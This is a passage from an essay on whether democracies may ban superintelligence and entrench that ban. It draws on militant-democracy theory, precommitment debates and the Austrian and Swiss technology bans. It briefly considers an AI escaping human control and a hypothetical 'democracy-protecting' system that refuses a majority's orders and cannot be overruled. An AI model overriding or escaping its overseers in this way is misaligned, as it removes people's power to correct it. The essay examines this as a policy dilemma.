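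Without the requirement of enmity towards democracy, the doctrine loses a limit on what it can ban. Few organisations want to abolish elections, but many affect them, including television networks, banks and social media companies. If an effect on democracy were enough to justify a ban, a government could close a newspaper for influencing voters. The first two premises prevent this by requiring that the people would permanently lose the power to decide. This condition is demanding, and a developer can fairly object that nobody can inspect an unbuilt system to check whether it meets the condition, in the way a judge can read a party's programme.

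### What a ban would cost democracy

Kirshner takes the rights of antidemocrats more seriously than Loewenstein did. Liberal Currents' *Antidemocratic Candidates and Democracy* explains that he bases the right to participate on having morally relevant interests at stake. A supporter of an extremist party still pays taxes and sends children to school, so political decisions affect him as much as anyone else. If the state bans his party, he loses the representatives he would have chosen, which is a real loss even if the ban is justified.

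A defensive measure can therefore itself harm democracy. Democracy suffers whether the state bans the party or stands by, a dilemma Schupmann credits Kirshner with naming "the paradox of militant democracy". Kirshner would let the state suppress participation only in limited circumstances, as Cato Unbound's *Antidemocratic Participation Revisited* (2020) notes, and would end a prohibition once it was no longer needed. He also thinks the state should help the people affected return to ordinary politics. In his view, the United States was right not to disenfranchise the Dixiecrats, Southern Democrats who opposed their party's civil rights programme in the late 1940s.

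A ban on superintelligence would harm democracy less than a party ban does, so it is easier to justify in that respect. AI researchers would keep their votes, and every candidate would stay on the ballot. If 40 per cent of voters wanted superintelligence, they would lose on a policy, as the losing side does in every election, and they could win next time.

However, if a ban also stopped research into whether developers could make superintelligence safe, voters would find it harder to judge the ban. Legislators could reduce this problem by leaving safety research on existing systems legal. Inspectors would also need new powers, which a government might misuse.

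What Kirshner says about large parties suggests another way to limit the damage. As a party grows, its members control it less and it affects everyone else more, so he thinks the state may regulate it more tightly. Similarly, a company with several enormous data centres has a weaker claim to be left alone than a student who trains a small model at home. A ban limited to the largest projects would spare nearly all researchers. But developers keep finding ways to do more with fewer chips, so a legislature might later have to choose between extending the ban to smaller projects and letting it fail.

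### Research, business and publication

Losses outside politics also count, and may well be larger. Germany's Basic Law protects freedom of research without listing exceptions, so the state may restrict it only to protect something else the constitution protects. Under Article 18, people can forfeit rights they have used to fight democracy. The article lists the freedom to teach but not the freedom to do research, apparently because the drafters did not think of research as a weapon against democracy.

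Yet Germany has made it a crime to clone a human embryo since 1991, five years before the birth of Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. This is a useful precedent because the legislature banned something nobody could yet do. But it is a rather easy case, because cloning people is a narrow aim with little commercial value. Companies would probably develop superintelligence with the same methods they use to improve ordinary AI products, so a ban would have to stop some work that people have good reasons to want.

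Freedom of enterprise is a weaker objection, since governments regularly forbid profitable products, such as asbestos and leaded petrol. The more serious loss would fall on people outside the industry. If superintelligence could cure a disease ten years sooner, some patients would die because of the ban. The democratic argument does not reduce this loss, and a legislature has to weigh it against the danger.

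In the 1990s, American export rules treated strong encryption software as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued the government, and a federal appeals panel decided in 1999 that his source code was protected speech. The court withdrew this ruling to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed the rules. The argument for treating a finished AI model as speech is weaker than it was for Bernstein's program, because the model consists mostly of billions of numbers that nobody reads for their ideas.

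A scientific paper about a new training method is plainly speech, and suppressing it would be the hardest part of a ban to justify. A sensible law would forbid building superintelligence but allow nearly all publication, even though some papers will help people who intend to break the law.

### The freedom to argue for superintelligence

Baume and Ragazzoni describe two traditions of dealing with antidemocrats. In the American model, the state tolerates antidemocratic ideas and punishes antidemocratic actions, while in the German model it also prohibits some ideas. Computer code is hard to classify as either an idea or an action, but training an AI system on tens of thousands of chips is clearly an action, so a ban on it would be compatible with both traditions.

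The writer in Mindplex insists that "if every voice must be counted, then ours must also be counted." His voice would still count under a ban on superintelligence. He could publish the same essay and found a party to promote superintelligence, and if the party won enough seats, it could repeal the ban like any ordinary statute. After West Germany banned the Communist Party in 1956, Communists could still vote, but they could not found a party to replace it.

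This matters most if a superintelligence ban is a mistake, because the people most likely to notice would be free to say so and to organise against it. A party ban, by contrast, removes an organisation that might have campaigned against it. Supporters of a superintelligence ban can therefore claim that it lets a democracy correct its mistakes in a way that Loewenstein's measures did not.

Opponents of the ban would be free to argue for superintelligence but not to build one to prove their point, which is a real disadvantage. But an opposition party also has to win an election before it can show how its policies would work, and voters judge it on arguments, experience abroad and partial evidence. The AI industry would have plenty of partial evidence from its existing products, and far more money for campaigning than most parties. A government could still try to prosecute advocates of superintelligence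 for inciting people to break the ban, so the ban should state that campaigning for its repeal is legal.

### A ban that has to reach everyone

Loewenstein's remedies applied within a single country. West Germany could ban its Communist Party whether or not France banned its own. A national ban on superintelligence would not be enough to protect a country's democracy, because a system built elsewhere could end self-government in every country.

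Mindplex argues that if Western countries banned the research, it would move to China or to places such as North Korea and Iran, and that criminals and terrorists might join in. The point about criminals is not very convincing at present, because the most advanced systems need data centres that are expensive and hard to hide. The objection about China is more serious. If a ban in democracies only gave a dictatorship the lead, it could raise the risk it was meant to lower, and premise 4 would fail.

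A workable ban therefore has to bind people in other countries. Self-government doesn't give Americans authority over a laboratory in India, however large the majority that supports the ban. They would have to appeal to the ordinary principle that a country may defend itself against serious harm from abroad, just as it may object if a neighbour poisons a shared river. That principle is respectable, but it isn't militant democracy, because a monarchy could appeal to it too.

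The same difficulty arises for countries that allow superintelligence. More than 95 per cent of the world's people live outside the United States, and they would have no vote on an American decision to let a company build it. If imposing a ban on foreigners is objectionable, imposing superintelligence on them seems at least as objectionable, especially since they could leave a treaty more easily than they could escape a system that nobody controls.

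The argument is hardest to apply to people who live under dictatorships. A treaty with China would bind more than a billion people who cannot vote their government out. They have no power of self-correction for the treaty to protect, so premise 1 seems not to apply to them. But they do have a chance of gaining that power, as South Koreans did in 1987, and permanent disempowerment would take that chance away. This extends the reasoning behind premise 1 to them and gives a reason for the ban, but it does not mean that they have consented to it.

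A worldwide treaty would need the consent of dictators, who could have reason to sign even if they don't care about democracy, because they too would lose power to a superintelligence that nobody could control. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, shows that democracies and dictatorships can agree to forbid the development of a technology. But the Soviet Union joined it and secretly kept a huge weapons programme, so a government's signature doesn't guarantee that it will comply. A worldwide ban is therefore possible in principle, though militant democracy can justify only part of it.

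### Slowing down or spreading out

Someone who accepts all this might still prefer a milder measure. Courts in many countries ask whether a restriction on a right is necessary, which means roughly that nothing less restrictive would achieve its purpose equally well. A ban would fail this test if a milder policy protected self-government just as reliably. If milder policies gave only partial protection, the ban would pass, although a legislature might still decide that the extra protection did not justify a ban.

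One option is to slow development, as OpenAI's proposed limits on capability would. Governments would have more time to intervene, and people would keep most of the benefits of AI.

A loose precedent is the open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in 2023, which asked laboratories to pause work for six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it, but as Mindplex points out, the major laboratories carried on. This is good evidence that companies will not slow down just because they are asked, though it doesn't show that they would defy a law.

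The better objection is that slow development can lead to the same outcome. Governments gain time, but unless they may also stop development, they cannot prevent the problem. If they may stop it, the policy starts to look like a conditional ban that has not yet taken effect. A speed limit would also be difficult to enforce on companies that want AI to take over AI research, since progress might accelerate just when the limit mattered most. Slowing down is probably the strongest alternative while AI systems are still weak enough to correct, but governments would still have to decide what to do once the systems are too powerful to correct.

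Another option is to distribute powerful AI as widely as possible. Constitutions divide power because nobody can safely hold all of it. The same reasoning supports putting AI in many hands, so that a would-be dictator would face opponents with similar tools. Publishing models openly would help universities and small countries as well as large companies.

But the most capable systems run on supercomputers, and a village with a copy of the software would still be no match for a company with a million chips. Developers also have strong commercial reasons to keep their best systems to themselves. And if a law overcame these obstacles, some of the thousands of people with access would misuse the system or lose control of it.

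Publication is also irreversible, because no later majority can take back a model that thousands of people have copied. So a vote to publish a superintelligence could be the kind of decision that premise 1 allows a democracy to refuse. This objection does not apply to weaker models, for which the benefits of competition and outside scrutiny can easily outweigh the risk.

### Public control and a system that protects democracy

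Some critics of militant democracy think it targets the wrong people. *Defending Democracy*, a conference paper, argues that the danger is the excessive and unaccountable power of elites, and it recommends an "anti-oligarchic" defence instead of bans on parties and opinions. The idea seems to fit AI well. If a handful of executives are making decisions that could affect everyone, the obvious response is to put them under public control.

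In 1946 the US Congress transferred the atomic programme from the army to a civilian commission. A legislature could likewise take over the leading AI companies, or require them to get its permission for each major project. Either would give the public a share of the profits and a say in how people use AI.

Public control works only as long as the public can enforce it. The commission's officials needed money from Congress every year, and Congress could dismiss or replace them by law. Officials in charge of a superintelligence might not need Congress. Nationalisation could make a takeover easier by giving the same people control of the army and the superintelligence. It would do nothing for foreigners, and it would not help if the system escaped everyone's control. For weaker systems, public control is a serious alternative to leaving the decisions to private companies, and it is compatible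 with a ban on superintelligence.

The most ambitious alternative is to build a superintelligence that protects democracy. Mindplex goes further, claiming that "good" superintelligence is the only workable safeguard against the bad kind, because it could detect and stop rogue systems much as antivirus software does with viruses. A law could require developers to train the system to support democratic government and could give outside auditors access to the training process. The audits would have to happen before the system existed, while its makers were still too weak to defy the law.

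Some people suggest doing this in two stages. Developers would first build an AI researcher that accepts correction and then order it to design a system that reliably defends democracy. This may be easier than designing the final system directly, but most of the difficulty would remain, because people would have to trust the AI researcher with a task whose result they could not check for themselves.

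Suppose the engineers succeed, and a majority then votes to abolish elections and orders the system to carry out the decision. The system fails to protect democracy if it obeys, but if it refuses, it is practising militant democracy and nobody can overrule it. A constitutional court that bans a party depends on the police to enforce its judgment, and a later generation can appoint different judges or write a new constitution. People living under this system could make such changes only if it allowed them.

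They would also need to decide in advance which democracy the machine should protect. If it defended the institutions of 2026, it might prevent people from ever discovering better ones. According to Nitzschner, recent theories of militant democracy have converged on protecting an essential minimum and leaving everything else open to political dispute. A system that protected only the people's power to change course would be much more attractive than one that protected today's parliaments. But this minimum would need interpretation in hard cases, and the machine would be its final interpreter.

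The protective system is still the alternative most worth investigating, because it is the only one of the four that might deliver the benefits of superintelligence permanently. But it is a poor reason to reject a ban now, because nobody knows how to build such a system and a mistake could be impossible to correct. A conditional ban would leave time to find out how, if it allowed the necessary research.

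### Defending democracy without prohibition

Prohibition is one of several ways to defend a democracy. In 2018 the political theorists Anthoula Malkopoulou and Ludvig Norman distinguished three models of democratic self-defence. In the militant model, the state restricts the rights of democracy's opponents. In the procedural model, it lets everyone compete on equal terms and protects democratic procedures against fraud and abuse. In the social model, it tries to remove the inequality and insecurity that make people turn against democracy.

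Malkopoulou (2022) writes in *Theories of democratic self-defence* that theorists have concentrated on justifying exclusion and dismissed toleration, although democracies use toleration more often. Applied to AI, the procedural model would mean no special law against superintelligence. Governments would enforce the ordinary laws on hacking, fraud, monopoly and campaign finance against AI companies, and voters would decide the rest. The great advantage is that nobody needs to predict the future. But procedures correct mistakes after they happen, so they can't correct a mistake that ends the procedures themselves.

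The social model goes back at least to the interwar years, when Swedish social democrats supported welfare and employment programmes partly to keep Nazism from spreading. In Germany, Hermann Heller wanted the constitution to secure social justice, and the Basic Law later described the country as a "social" as well as a democratic state. The philosopher Kjartan Koch Mikalsen defends this approach in *Democratic Self-Defense* (Blog of the APA, 2025), citing research that links inequality to declining trust in democratic institutions and to the influence of the rich over legislation. He adds that party bans may strengthen populists who already claim that a corrupt elite is working against the people, and he thinks that things have already gone too far by the time a democracy needs such measures.

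For AI, a social defence might mean giving citizens shares in AI companies, strengthening unions, or retraining people before they lose their jobs. These policies could preserve ordinary people's bargaining power while AI is still replacing them one occupation at a time. They address gradual disempowerment better than a ban on superintelligence does.

Social reforms such as sharing AI profits more fairly are no use against a system that has already escaped control. They also take years, and voters who own shares in AI companies might become less willing to restrain them. A democracy could combine the three models by banning superintelligence, applying ordinary law to existing AI and spreading the gains more evenly. The last two policies would be worth having even if the danger from superintelligence turned out to be exaggerated. The three models do show that someone can reject the ban and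 still be a sincere defender of democracy.

### Whether a ban would be rule by experts

A remaining objection is that a ban can look like technocracy, in which experts make the decisions and voters are expected to trust them. Supporters of a ban say they want to keep decisions in the hands of the people, but they rely heavily on scientists to explain why the people should not choose superintelligence. Scientists would also help to define what the law forbids and to decide when it was safe to lift the ban.

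The objection has roots in the history of militant democracy. Loewenstein thought emotional propaganda easily swayed the masses, and he wanted responsible elites to protect liberty. After 1945, European governments gave more power to constitutional courts and other unelected bodies, partly to prevent another collapse like that of the 1930s. Militant democrats and technocrats thus both tend to see voters as a danger and to hand important decisions to specialists.

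Mikalsen answers a related charge against the social model, that it treats some citizens as unable to think for themselves. Everyone can be swayed in irrational ways, he argues, so it is not elitist to worry about the conditions that make this more likely. He also thinks that elected officials have a duty to maintain the institutions that democracy depends on. Both replies can be adapted to AI. The case for a ban assumes that nobody, including the best engineers, yet knows how to control a superintelligence, not that voters are stupid.

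Without a ban, a few hundred experts at a few companies would still decide whether to build superintelligence and how much risk to accept, and they would answer mainly to their investors. Rule by a superintelligence would be pure technocracy, since its claim to govern would rest entirely on superior knowledge. A law that an elected legislature has debated, and can repeal, gives ordinary people more influence than they would have under either the companies or a superintelligence.

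The reply is less successful when scientists can block a decision as well as inform it. The Future of Life Institute would lift its proposed ban only with strong public support and scientific consensus. The first condition is democratic because it gives the public a veto over building superintelligence. But the second lets scientists keep the ban in place even if most citizens have heard their doubts and want to go ahead. Someone would also have to decide which scientists count, and many of the best qualified work for AI companies. It would be more democratic to require the legislature to hear the scientists and publish their disagreements before it votes, and to let it vote against their advice.

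## Whether a ban may be put beyond ordinary repeal

Premise 5 is that the people who enact a ban may put it beyond ordinary repeal. Such entrenchment comes in degrees, and the case for a mild form is much better than the case for an extreme one.

### From ordinary law to the eternity clause

A majority that passes an ordinary law can repeal it the next day. Britain protects even basic rights with an ordinary law. Hohnerlein explains in *Democratic Revisability and the Legitimacy of Constitutional Entrenchments* that the Human Rights Act of 1998 lets judges point out that a statute conflicts with those rights, but Parliament makes the final decision.

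A constitution can instead require delay or repeated votes. Sweden's parliament amends the constitution by passing the same text twice by simple majority, with a general election in between. A majority that survives the election can therefore always amend the constitution. Ireland requires a simple majority in both houses and then a referendum.

A supermajority rule is a bigger step, because it lets a minority block a change indefinitely. Under Article 79(2) of Germany's Basic Law, an amendment needs two-thirds of the members of the lower house and two-thirds of the votes in the upper house (English text from the Constitute Project's *Germany 1949 (rev. 2014)*). The American rule is so demanding that, according to *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?*, every current proposal to amend the US Constitution is doomed to fail for now.

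The strongest protection against repeal is an unamendable clause, which lawyers also call an eternity clause. The best-known example is Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law, which rules out any amendment that affects the division of the country into states, the states' participation in principle in making federal law, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20. Article 1 protects human dignity. Article 20, in Schupmann's list, commits Germany to being a democracy, a republic, a federal state, a social state and a state under the rule of law.

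Article 79(3) permits a great deal of change. Germans could adopt a different voting system or merge some of their states, and in 1993 they sharply restricted the constitutional right to asylum. The Federal Constitutional Court has also read the clause narrowly and has never struck down an amendment under it. In 1970, over three dissents, it upheld an amendment that let the state tap people's telephones without telling them or letting them challenge the tapping in court.

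Article 79(3), the eternity clause in Germany's Basic Law, does not list itself among the provisions it protects. If parliament could repeal it by a two-thirds vote, it could then abolish democracy. Hohnerlein notes that in many legal systems an eternity clause is assumed to protect itself as well, though scholars still dispute this. The clause also has to be enforced, which in Germany is the job of the Federal Constitutional Court.

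Germany's eternity clause, Article 79(3), doesn't mention technology, and it isn't clear that parliament could add an AI ban to it. In 1968 parliament inserted a right to resist anyone trying to abolish the constitutional order into Article 20. Most German commentators think the eternity clause doesn't cover this addition, because a parliament using the amending power cannot stop a later parliament with the same power from undoing its amendments. If they are right, only a new constitution could make a ban on superintelligence unamendable.

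### How long an ordinary ban would last

Supporters of a ban have a good reason to want it to be harder to repeal than an ordinary law. Suppose each parliament sits for four years and has a 5 per cent chance of lifting the ban. The ban's chance of lasting a century, or 25 parliaments, is then about 28 per cent (0.95^25). If two successive parliaments had to vote for repeal, that chance would rise to about 94 per cent.

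These figures assume that the 5 per cent never changes and that each parliament decides independently of the one before. The second assumption is especially doubtful, because a parliament that votes for repeal probably reflects a shift in public opinion, and such shifts often last longer than four years. The last column of the table therefore assumes that a parliament has a 50 per cent chance of voting for repeal if the previous one did.

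| Chance that a parliament votes for repeal | Ban survives 25 parliaments if one vote is enough | If two successive votes are needed, independent | If two successive votes are needed, second follows the first half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78% | 99.8% | 89% |
| 5% | 28% | 94% | 55% |
| 10% | 7% | 80% | 31% |

Independence thus accounts for much of the 94 per cent. A second vote still helps in every row, most of all when repeal is fairly likely.

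The calculation also treats the first repeal as final. For most laws this would be a mistake. Britain nationalised its steel industry twice in the twentieth century and privatised it twice, and voters could judge the results each time. But restoring a ban on superintelligence would be useless once somebody had built a superintelligence. If nobody yet knew how to build one, a later parliament could still restore the ban in time, so the table overstates the danger in the early decades.

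An entrenched ban also covers only one country. If five countries could build superintelligence and each had its own ban, with a 5 per cent chance of repeal per parliament, the chance of all five ordinary laws surviving the century would be about 0.2 per cent. If repeal required two independent votes in each country, the chance would be about 75 per cent. Entrenching the ban in one country does much less good if the others can easily repeal theirs.

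### What the living owe to the dead and the unborn

Thomas Jefferson thought that one generation had no right to bind the next. In a letter to James Madison in September 1789, he wrote that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use a property and enjoy its produce without owning or ruining it. Jefferson worked out from mortality tables that most adults alive at any moment would be dead in about 19 years, and he concluded that every constitution and law should lapse after that time. He thought the power to repeal laws was not enough, because factions, unfair representation and inertia would keep bad laws alive.

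Thomas Paine condemned rule by past generations more angrily than Jefferson did, but he accepted their laws more readily. In *Rights of Man* (1791) he attacked the idea that the English Parliament of 1688 could bind posterity for ever, and called governing from beyond the grave "the most ridiculous and insolent of all tyrannies". He thought an old law could legitimately remain in force because the living could repeal it and had chosen not to. Paine could therefore have accepted a 200-year-old ban on superintelligence as long as it was an ordinary statute, whereas Jefferson would have wanted it to expire after 19 years.

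Jefferson's rule would be risky for this ban, which could lapse through neglect without any majority deciding that superintelligence was safe. Madison raised a similar worry in his reply, that old laws might expire before people agreed on new ones. He also pointed out that the dead leave improvements as well as burdens, and that the living may fairly owe something in return for the improvements.

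Jefferson's principle that the earth belongs in usufruct to the living also gives a reason not to build superintelligence. A usufruct is a right to use property without destroying it. A generation that built a system nobody could remove would bind its successors far more tightly than any constitution has. Anyone who accepts Jefferson's principle should therefore object to both an unamendable ban and an irremovable superintelligence.

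*The Rise of the Constitutional Protection of Future Generations* (Araújo and Koessler, 2022) counted 81 of 196 constitutions that explicitly mentioned future generations as of 2021, a trend that began in the early 1990s. Many of these references are general, and a court can do little with them unless another provision gives them content.

In *Green Constitutionalism* (2007), Kristian Skagen Ekeli proposed a "posterity provision" to protect the vital needs of future people. It would have substantive and procedural elements, and it is meant to make officials think further ahead and to improve public debate about decisions with distant effects. The argument for such a provision is strong because future people can't vote against a majority that harms them.

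To support the democratic case for a ban on superintelligence, however, the provision would have to protect future people's options, and above all their power to choose between them. Protecting their vital needs would not be enough, because a kind superintelligence could meet all of those needs after self-government had ended.

But a rigid ban would also remove an option. *Legitimate Intergenerational Constitutionalism* identifies two worries about constitutional provisions meant to help future generations: the provisions may threaten those generations' sovereignty, and their content may be impossible to adapt when circumstances and interests change. Both worries are serious for AI, where a rule can be out of date within a couple of years.

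Ekeli has also proposed a milder rule that would let a third of legislators delay a bill that could seriously harm future generations until after the next election, or demand a referendum on it. This would give the minority time to persuade people but not the power to block the bill permanently. The judges in *Neubauer*, the German climate decision, showed similar restraint when they required parliament to plan for protecting future freedom but did not write the plan themselves.

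### Ulysses and the voters of 2060

The classic defence of self-binding comes from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them not to release him however much he begs. Spinoza used the story to explain how a king might sensibly make laws he could not repeal. Jon Elster, a Norwegian political theorist, analysed it in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) as a case of acting rationally by limiting one's own later choices. On this view, a people may entrench its basic principles while it is calm because it knows it may panic later.

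Stephen Holmes gave a different defence in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988), which begins with Rousseau's remark that it is absurd for the will to put itself in chains for the future. Holmes thinks some such constraints are useful. A group can't decide anything until it has settled how to decide, and it would never get to the substance if every vote could reopen that question. By fixing the procedure, the founders of a constitution enable later generations to act together.

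The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron attacked both defences in work that includes *Precommitment and Disagreement* (1998). Kis (2009) sets out Waldron's objections in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*. Waldron replies to Holmes that choosing a procedure is not really self-binding, because it excludes no particular decision. Ulysses excludes one thing, swimming to the island. An AI ban also excludes one thing, so Holmes's argument doesn't directly support entrenching one. It supports entrenching elections and, at most, whatever elections need to have any effect.

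Waldron's main objection is that citizens keep disagreeing in good faith, whereas Ulysses is one man who is lucid at one time and bewitched at another. When a later majority wants to change an entrenched rule, opinion has shifted, and there is no reason to call the older opinion the people's real will and the newer one madness. He adds that Ulysses gives his crew an exact order, whereas judges who apply an abstract principle have to use their own judgement. He also thinks panics are short, so a delaying procedure could deal with them while leaving the majority in charge.

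Suppose a parliament entrenches a ban in 2027 and a majority wants to lift it in 2060. If the Ulysses story applies, the judgment of the voters of 2060 is impaired, as his was by the Sirens' song. It might be, for example if a rival power had frightened them or an AI company had promised to cure their children. But they might also have read 33 years of safety research that did not exist in 2027, which would make them better judges than the earlier voters. Ulysses also knew that the danger would end once his ship had passed the island, and his crew were to untie him then, so his precaution looks more like a conditional ban than a permanent one.

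Elster later became more sceptical. In *Ulysses Unbound*, he stressed that people who write constitutions are often trying to bind others, whereas many writers had described constitutions as self-binding. *Ulysses Rebound*, a 2025 dissertation, argues that both sides of the dispute wrongly assume a commitment has to be self-imposed to be real. If that is right, supporters of a ban don't need to claim that the voters of 2060 bound themselves, but they still need to give those voters a reason for keeping them bound.

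Kis tries to supply one without treating later voters as irrational. He accepts that people disagree in good faith, and assumes that both voters and officials are trying to do what is right. But some procedures are more likely than others to produce correct decisions, he argues, and even reasonable people can commit themselves to the better procedure. He also warns that Waldron's objections would apply equally to an ordinary parliament, which Waldron wants to defend, because elected representatives may also disagree with most voters and don't take exact orders from them either.

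Kis's idea can be applied to the rule that two successive parliaments must vote for repeal. Suppose superintelligence is still unsafe, and each parliament has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly believing it is safe. Over 25 parliaments, the chance of a mistaken repeal is about 72 per cent if one vote is enough and about 6 per cent if two are needed. Now suppose superintelligence has become safe, and each parliament has an 80 per cent chance of recognising this. If each parliament lasts four years, repeal takes about 5 years on average with one vote and about 11 with two.

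The second vote therefore delays any benefits of a safe superintelligence by about six years. A great many people could die in that time from diseases it might have cured. But this harm is limited, while a mistaken repeal could end self-government permanently. The same delay would be hard to justify for an ordinary policy such as a tax rate, which parliament can correct the following year.

Schwartzberg, in *Democracy and Legal Change* (2007), is suspicious of putting laws beyond ordinary repeal. She argues that changing the law is a basic and attractive democratic activity, in which democrats have taken pride since ancient Athens. Unamendable laws have typically served strategic purposes and sometimes unjust ones. The US Constitution of 1787, for example, prohibited any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves. Lawmakers also make mistakes, and an unamendable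 clause prevents later voters from correcting them.

Her argument is strongest against irrevocable laws. Brettschneider (2008), reviewing her book, says she uses "entrenchment" to mean putting law beyond the reach of both ordinary majorities and the amendment procedure. A rule that requires two votes does not go that far.

But strategic entrenchment also happens with weaker rules. Hohnerlein describes how Chile's electoral system, a legacy of the Pinochet dictatorship, normally split each district's two seats between the two leading lists, because a list needed twice as many votes as its rival to take both. Changing the system required a four-sevenths majority in both chambers, so the right could block reform until 2015, even though the left won large majorities of the vote. An AI company might similarly support an entrenched ban that set the limit just above its own best system and stopped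 competitors from overtaking it.

### A ban that nobody could correct

An unamendable ban could not be corrected, even though its justification is self-correction. This is the central difficulty with premise 5, and a large vote for the ban would not remove it. Waldron has pointed out that a people could vote democratically for an undemocratic policy. González-Ricoy (2013), in *A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights*, defends self-binding against this criticism, but the criticism at least shows that a constraint is not democratic merely because people voted for it.

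One reply is that the ban removes a single option and leaves people free to decide everything else, whereas an uncontrollable superintelligence could take away every decision. This is true, so an unamendable ban would not end self-government in van den Bergh's sense. But a legislature could also say that an unamendable ban on divorce removes only a single option. Losing one option forever is a minor loss only if the option isn't worth much, and superintelligence might be worth an enormous amount if someone learned to control it.

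A better reply is that an unamendable clause is weaker than it sounds, because people have to enforce it and can stop doing so. Hohnerlein notes that no law can prevent a revolution, and that some constitutions, including those of Bolivia, Colombia and Ecuador, provide a lawful way to replace them entirely. Judges may also refuse to apply an unamendable rule, as happened with Honduras's presidential term limit. So people can still correct an unamendable clause in practice, though with great difficulty, whereas nobody might be able to overrule a superintelligence. Still, it is odd to recommend such a clause on the grounds that people could break it if they had to.

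The case for banning superintelligence depends on premise 3, which is an estimate of a danger. An unamendable ban would make today's rough estimate permanently binding, even though people will know more about the danger in 2060 than they do now. Article 79(3) of the German Basic Law doesn't have this problem, because it protects democracy directly and its justification doesn't depend on a forecast.

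Repeated votes avoid the difficulty, because a majority that lasts through an election can always lift the ban. A supermajority rule is harder to judge. Hohnerlein asks why a rule should remain in force when only a minority still wants it, even if nearly everyone supported it at the start. If repeal needs a two-thirds vote, 34 per cent of legislators could indefinitely stop the other 66 per cent from acting on better evidence. But America's ban on alcohol was part of its Constitution, and the country repealed it in 1933, less than 14 years after it took effect. A supermajority rule doesn't always prevent repeal when a people has clearly changed its mind, but it can leave the majority dependent on votes from the minority.

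### Reactors in Austria and embryos in Switzerland

At least two democracies have put technology bans into constitutional law. In November 1978 Austria held a referendum on whether to switch on a nuclear power station it had built at Zwentendorf. The opponents won by fewer than 30,000 votes out of more than three million. Parliament banned nuclear power by ordinary statute a month later, and the reactor never ran. Supporters of nuclear power later tried and failed to reopen the question, and the Chernobyl disaster in 1986 made their task much harder.

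The ban survived as an ordinary statute for more than twenty years before parliament made it constitutional law in 1999. Austria's experience is therefore weak evidence that a technology ban needs entrenchment, and somewhat better evidence that it needs public support. Repeal now requires a two-thirds majority in the lower house. This is less exceptional than it sounds, because Austrian parties have often used constitutional law for ordinary purposes. Hohnerlein reports that grand coalitions in particular passed many amendments that served party interests.

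The Austrian ban is also narrow. It forbids nuclear weapons and power stations, but the Technical University of Vienna kept running its small research reactor. A ban on superintelligence could similarly allow research on weaker systems. However, Austrian law cannot close the nuclear plant that the Czech Republic operates near the border. Austrians therefore still face part of the risk from reactors, and a similar national ban on superintelligence might leave them facing nearly all of the risk.

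In 1992, Swiss voters approved a constitutional ban on altering the genes of human reproductive cells and embryos, and the new constitution of 1999 extended it to every form of cloning. The ban has no expiry date, but voters can change it by a majority of the votes cast nationally and a majority of the cantons, and 100,000 citizens can force a vote on a change.

The same article, now Article 119, contained a technical rule that doctors providing fertility treatment could develop only as many embryos outside the body as they could implant immediately. The rule was meant to prevent spare embryos, but it made it impractical to test embryos for serious inherited diseases and choose a healthy one. In June 2015, 62 per cent of voters agreed to allow as many embryos as the treatment requires. A statute now sets the exact limit at twelve per cycle. The bans on cloning and on altering embryos' genes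 did not change.

The technical rule lasted 23 years before medical advances made it outdated, and the Swiss could correct it without reopening the rest of the article. If the constitution had made the whole article unamendable, parents at risk of passing on a fatal disease would still have faced a limit that no longer made much sense. Rules that don't set a number can also go out of date. Altering an embryo's genes might one day be a safe way to prevent disease, and the Swiss would then have to decide whether they had banned it because it was dangerous or because they thought it was wrong in itself.

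### Entrenching the end and leaving the means open

The Swiss experience suggests a way out of the central difficulty. A constitution could entrench the goal, that humans keep the power to decide, and leave the means, such as a particular limit on computing power, to ordinary law. The constitution might forbid public authorities to permit any AI system that could permanently take away the people's power to make and revise collective decisions. A statute would then specify which systems the rule currently covers, and parliament would update it as the technology changed.

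Hohnerlein's theory supports this division. He thinks a constitution should set standards for legislation without deciding policy in advance. He would even allow an unamendable clause to protect the basic idea of free and equal people governing themselves through law, but not to protect any specific form of it, such as federalism. Schupmann finds a similar division in Rawls, who wanted to take basic liberties off the political agenda permanently but let elected legislators decide matters that require balancing competing goods. A limit on computing power requires such balancing.

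The solution works well if safe superintelligence becomes possible and "safe" means that people can still correct it, overrule it and switch it off. Such a system would not take away their power to decide, so the entrenched rule would not forbid it, and Parliament would only need to change the statute to allow it. The entrenched rule would stay in force for centuries without keeping anyone from a cure for cancer.

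It works less well if "safe" means only that the system would treat people kindly. A superintelligence that nobody could remove would violate the entrenched rule however well it governed. Under Premise 1, a democracy *may* refuse such a ruler, but an unamendable end would require it to refuse, which is a much stronger claim. Supporters can defend that claim with Mill's argument about slavery, since the majority would be giving away other people's freedom as well as its own. That seems a good reason to make acceptance very difficult, but less clearly a reason to make it impossible, because a people facing extinction from some other cause might reasonably prefer a kind guardian.

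A vaguer entrenched rule also depends more on the people who interpret it. Inspectors can check whether a company has exceeded a limit on computing power, but nobody has a reliable test for whether a system could permanently take power from the people. Judges would have to listen to rival experts and guess. If they deferred to parliament, a careless majority could declare that its favourite system met the standard, and the entrenched clause would protect very little. If they didn't defer, a few judges could keep a safe technology from everyone because they had misunderstood the evidence.

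A legislature could reduce this problem by entrenching part of the procedure as well. Parliament could tighten the technical limit by a simple majority at any time, but loosening it would take two votes with an election between them, and the government would have to publish the safety evidence before each vote. Voters could then judge the evidence and remove the members they thought had got it wrong. A majority that lasted through the election could still loosen the limit.

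Such a rule should also prevent any law that loosened the limit from taking effect until the court had finished reviewing it. Courts normally strike down unconstitutional laws after parliament has passed them. That is soon enough for a bad electoral law, because judges can order a new election, but it might be much too late here if a company had its chips ready and started training the day after the vote.

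## Where the argument has been abused

Most safeguards in a ban on superintelligence would depend on the honesty of the ministers, inspectors and judges who apply it. The history of militant democracy gives some reason to worry about relying on their honesty. Governments, armies and courts have prosecuted peace campaigners, cancelled an election and dissolved the largest party in a parliament, all in the name of democracy. Some of the people responsible faced a real threat, and many were probably sincere, so their mistakes are more instructive than a cynical dictator's.

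### West Germany's search for substitute Communists

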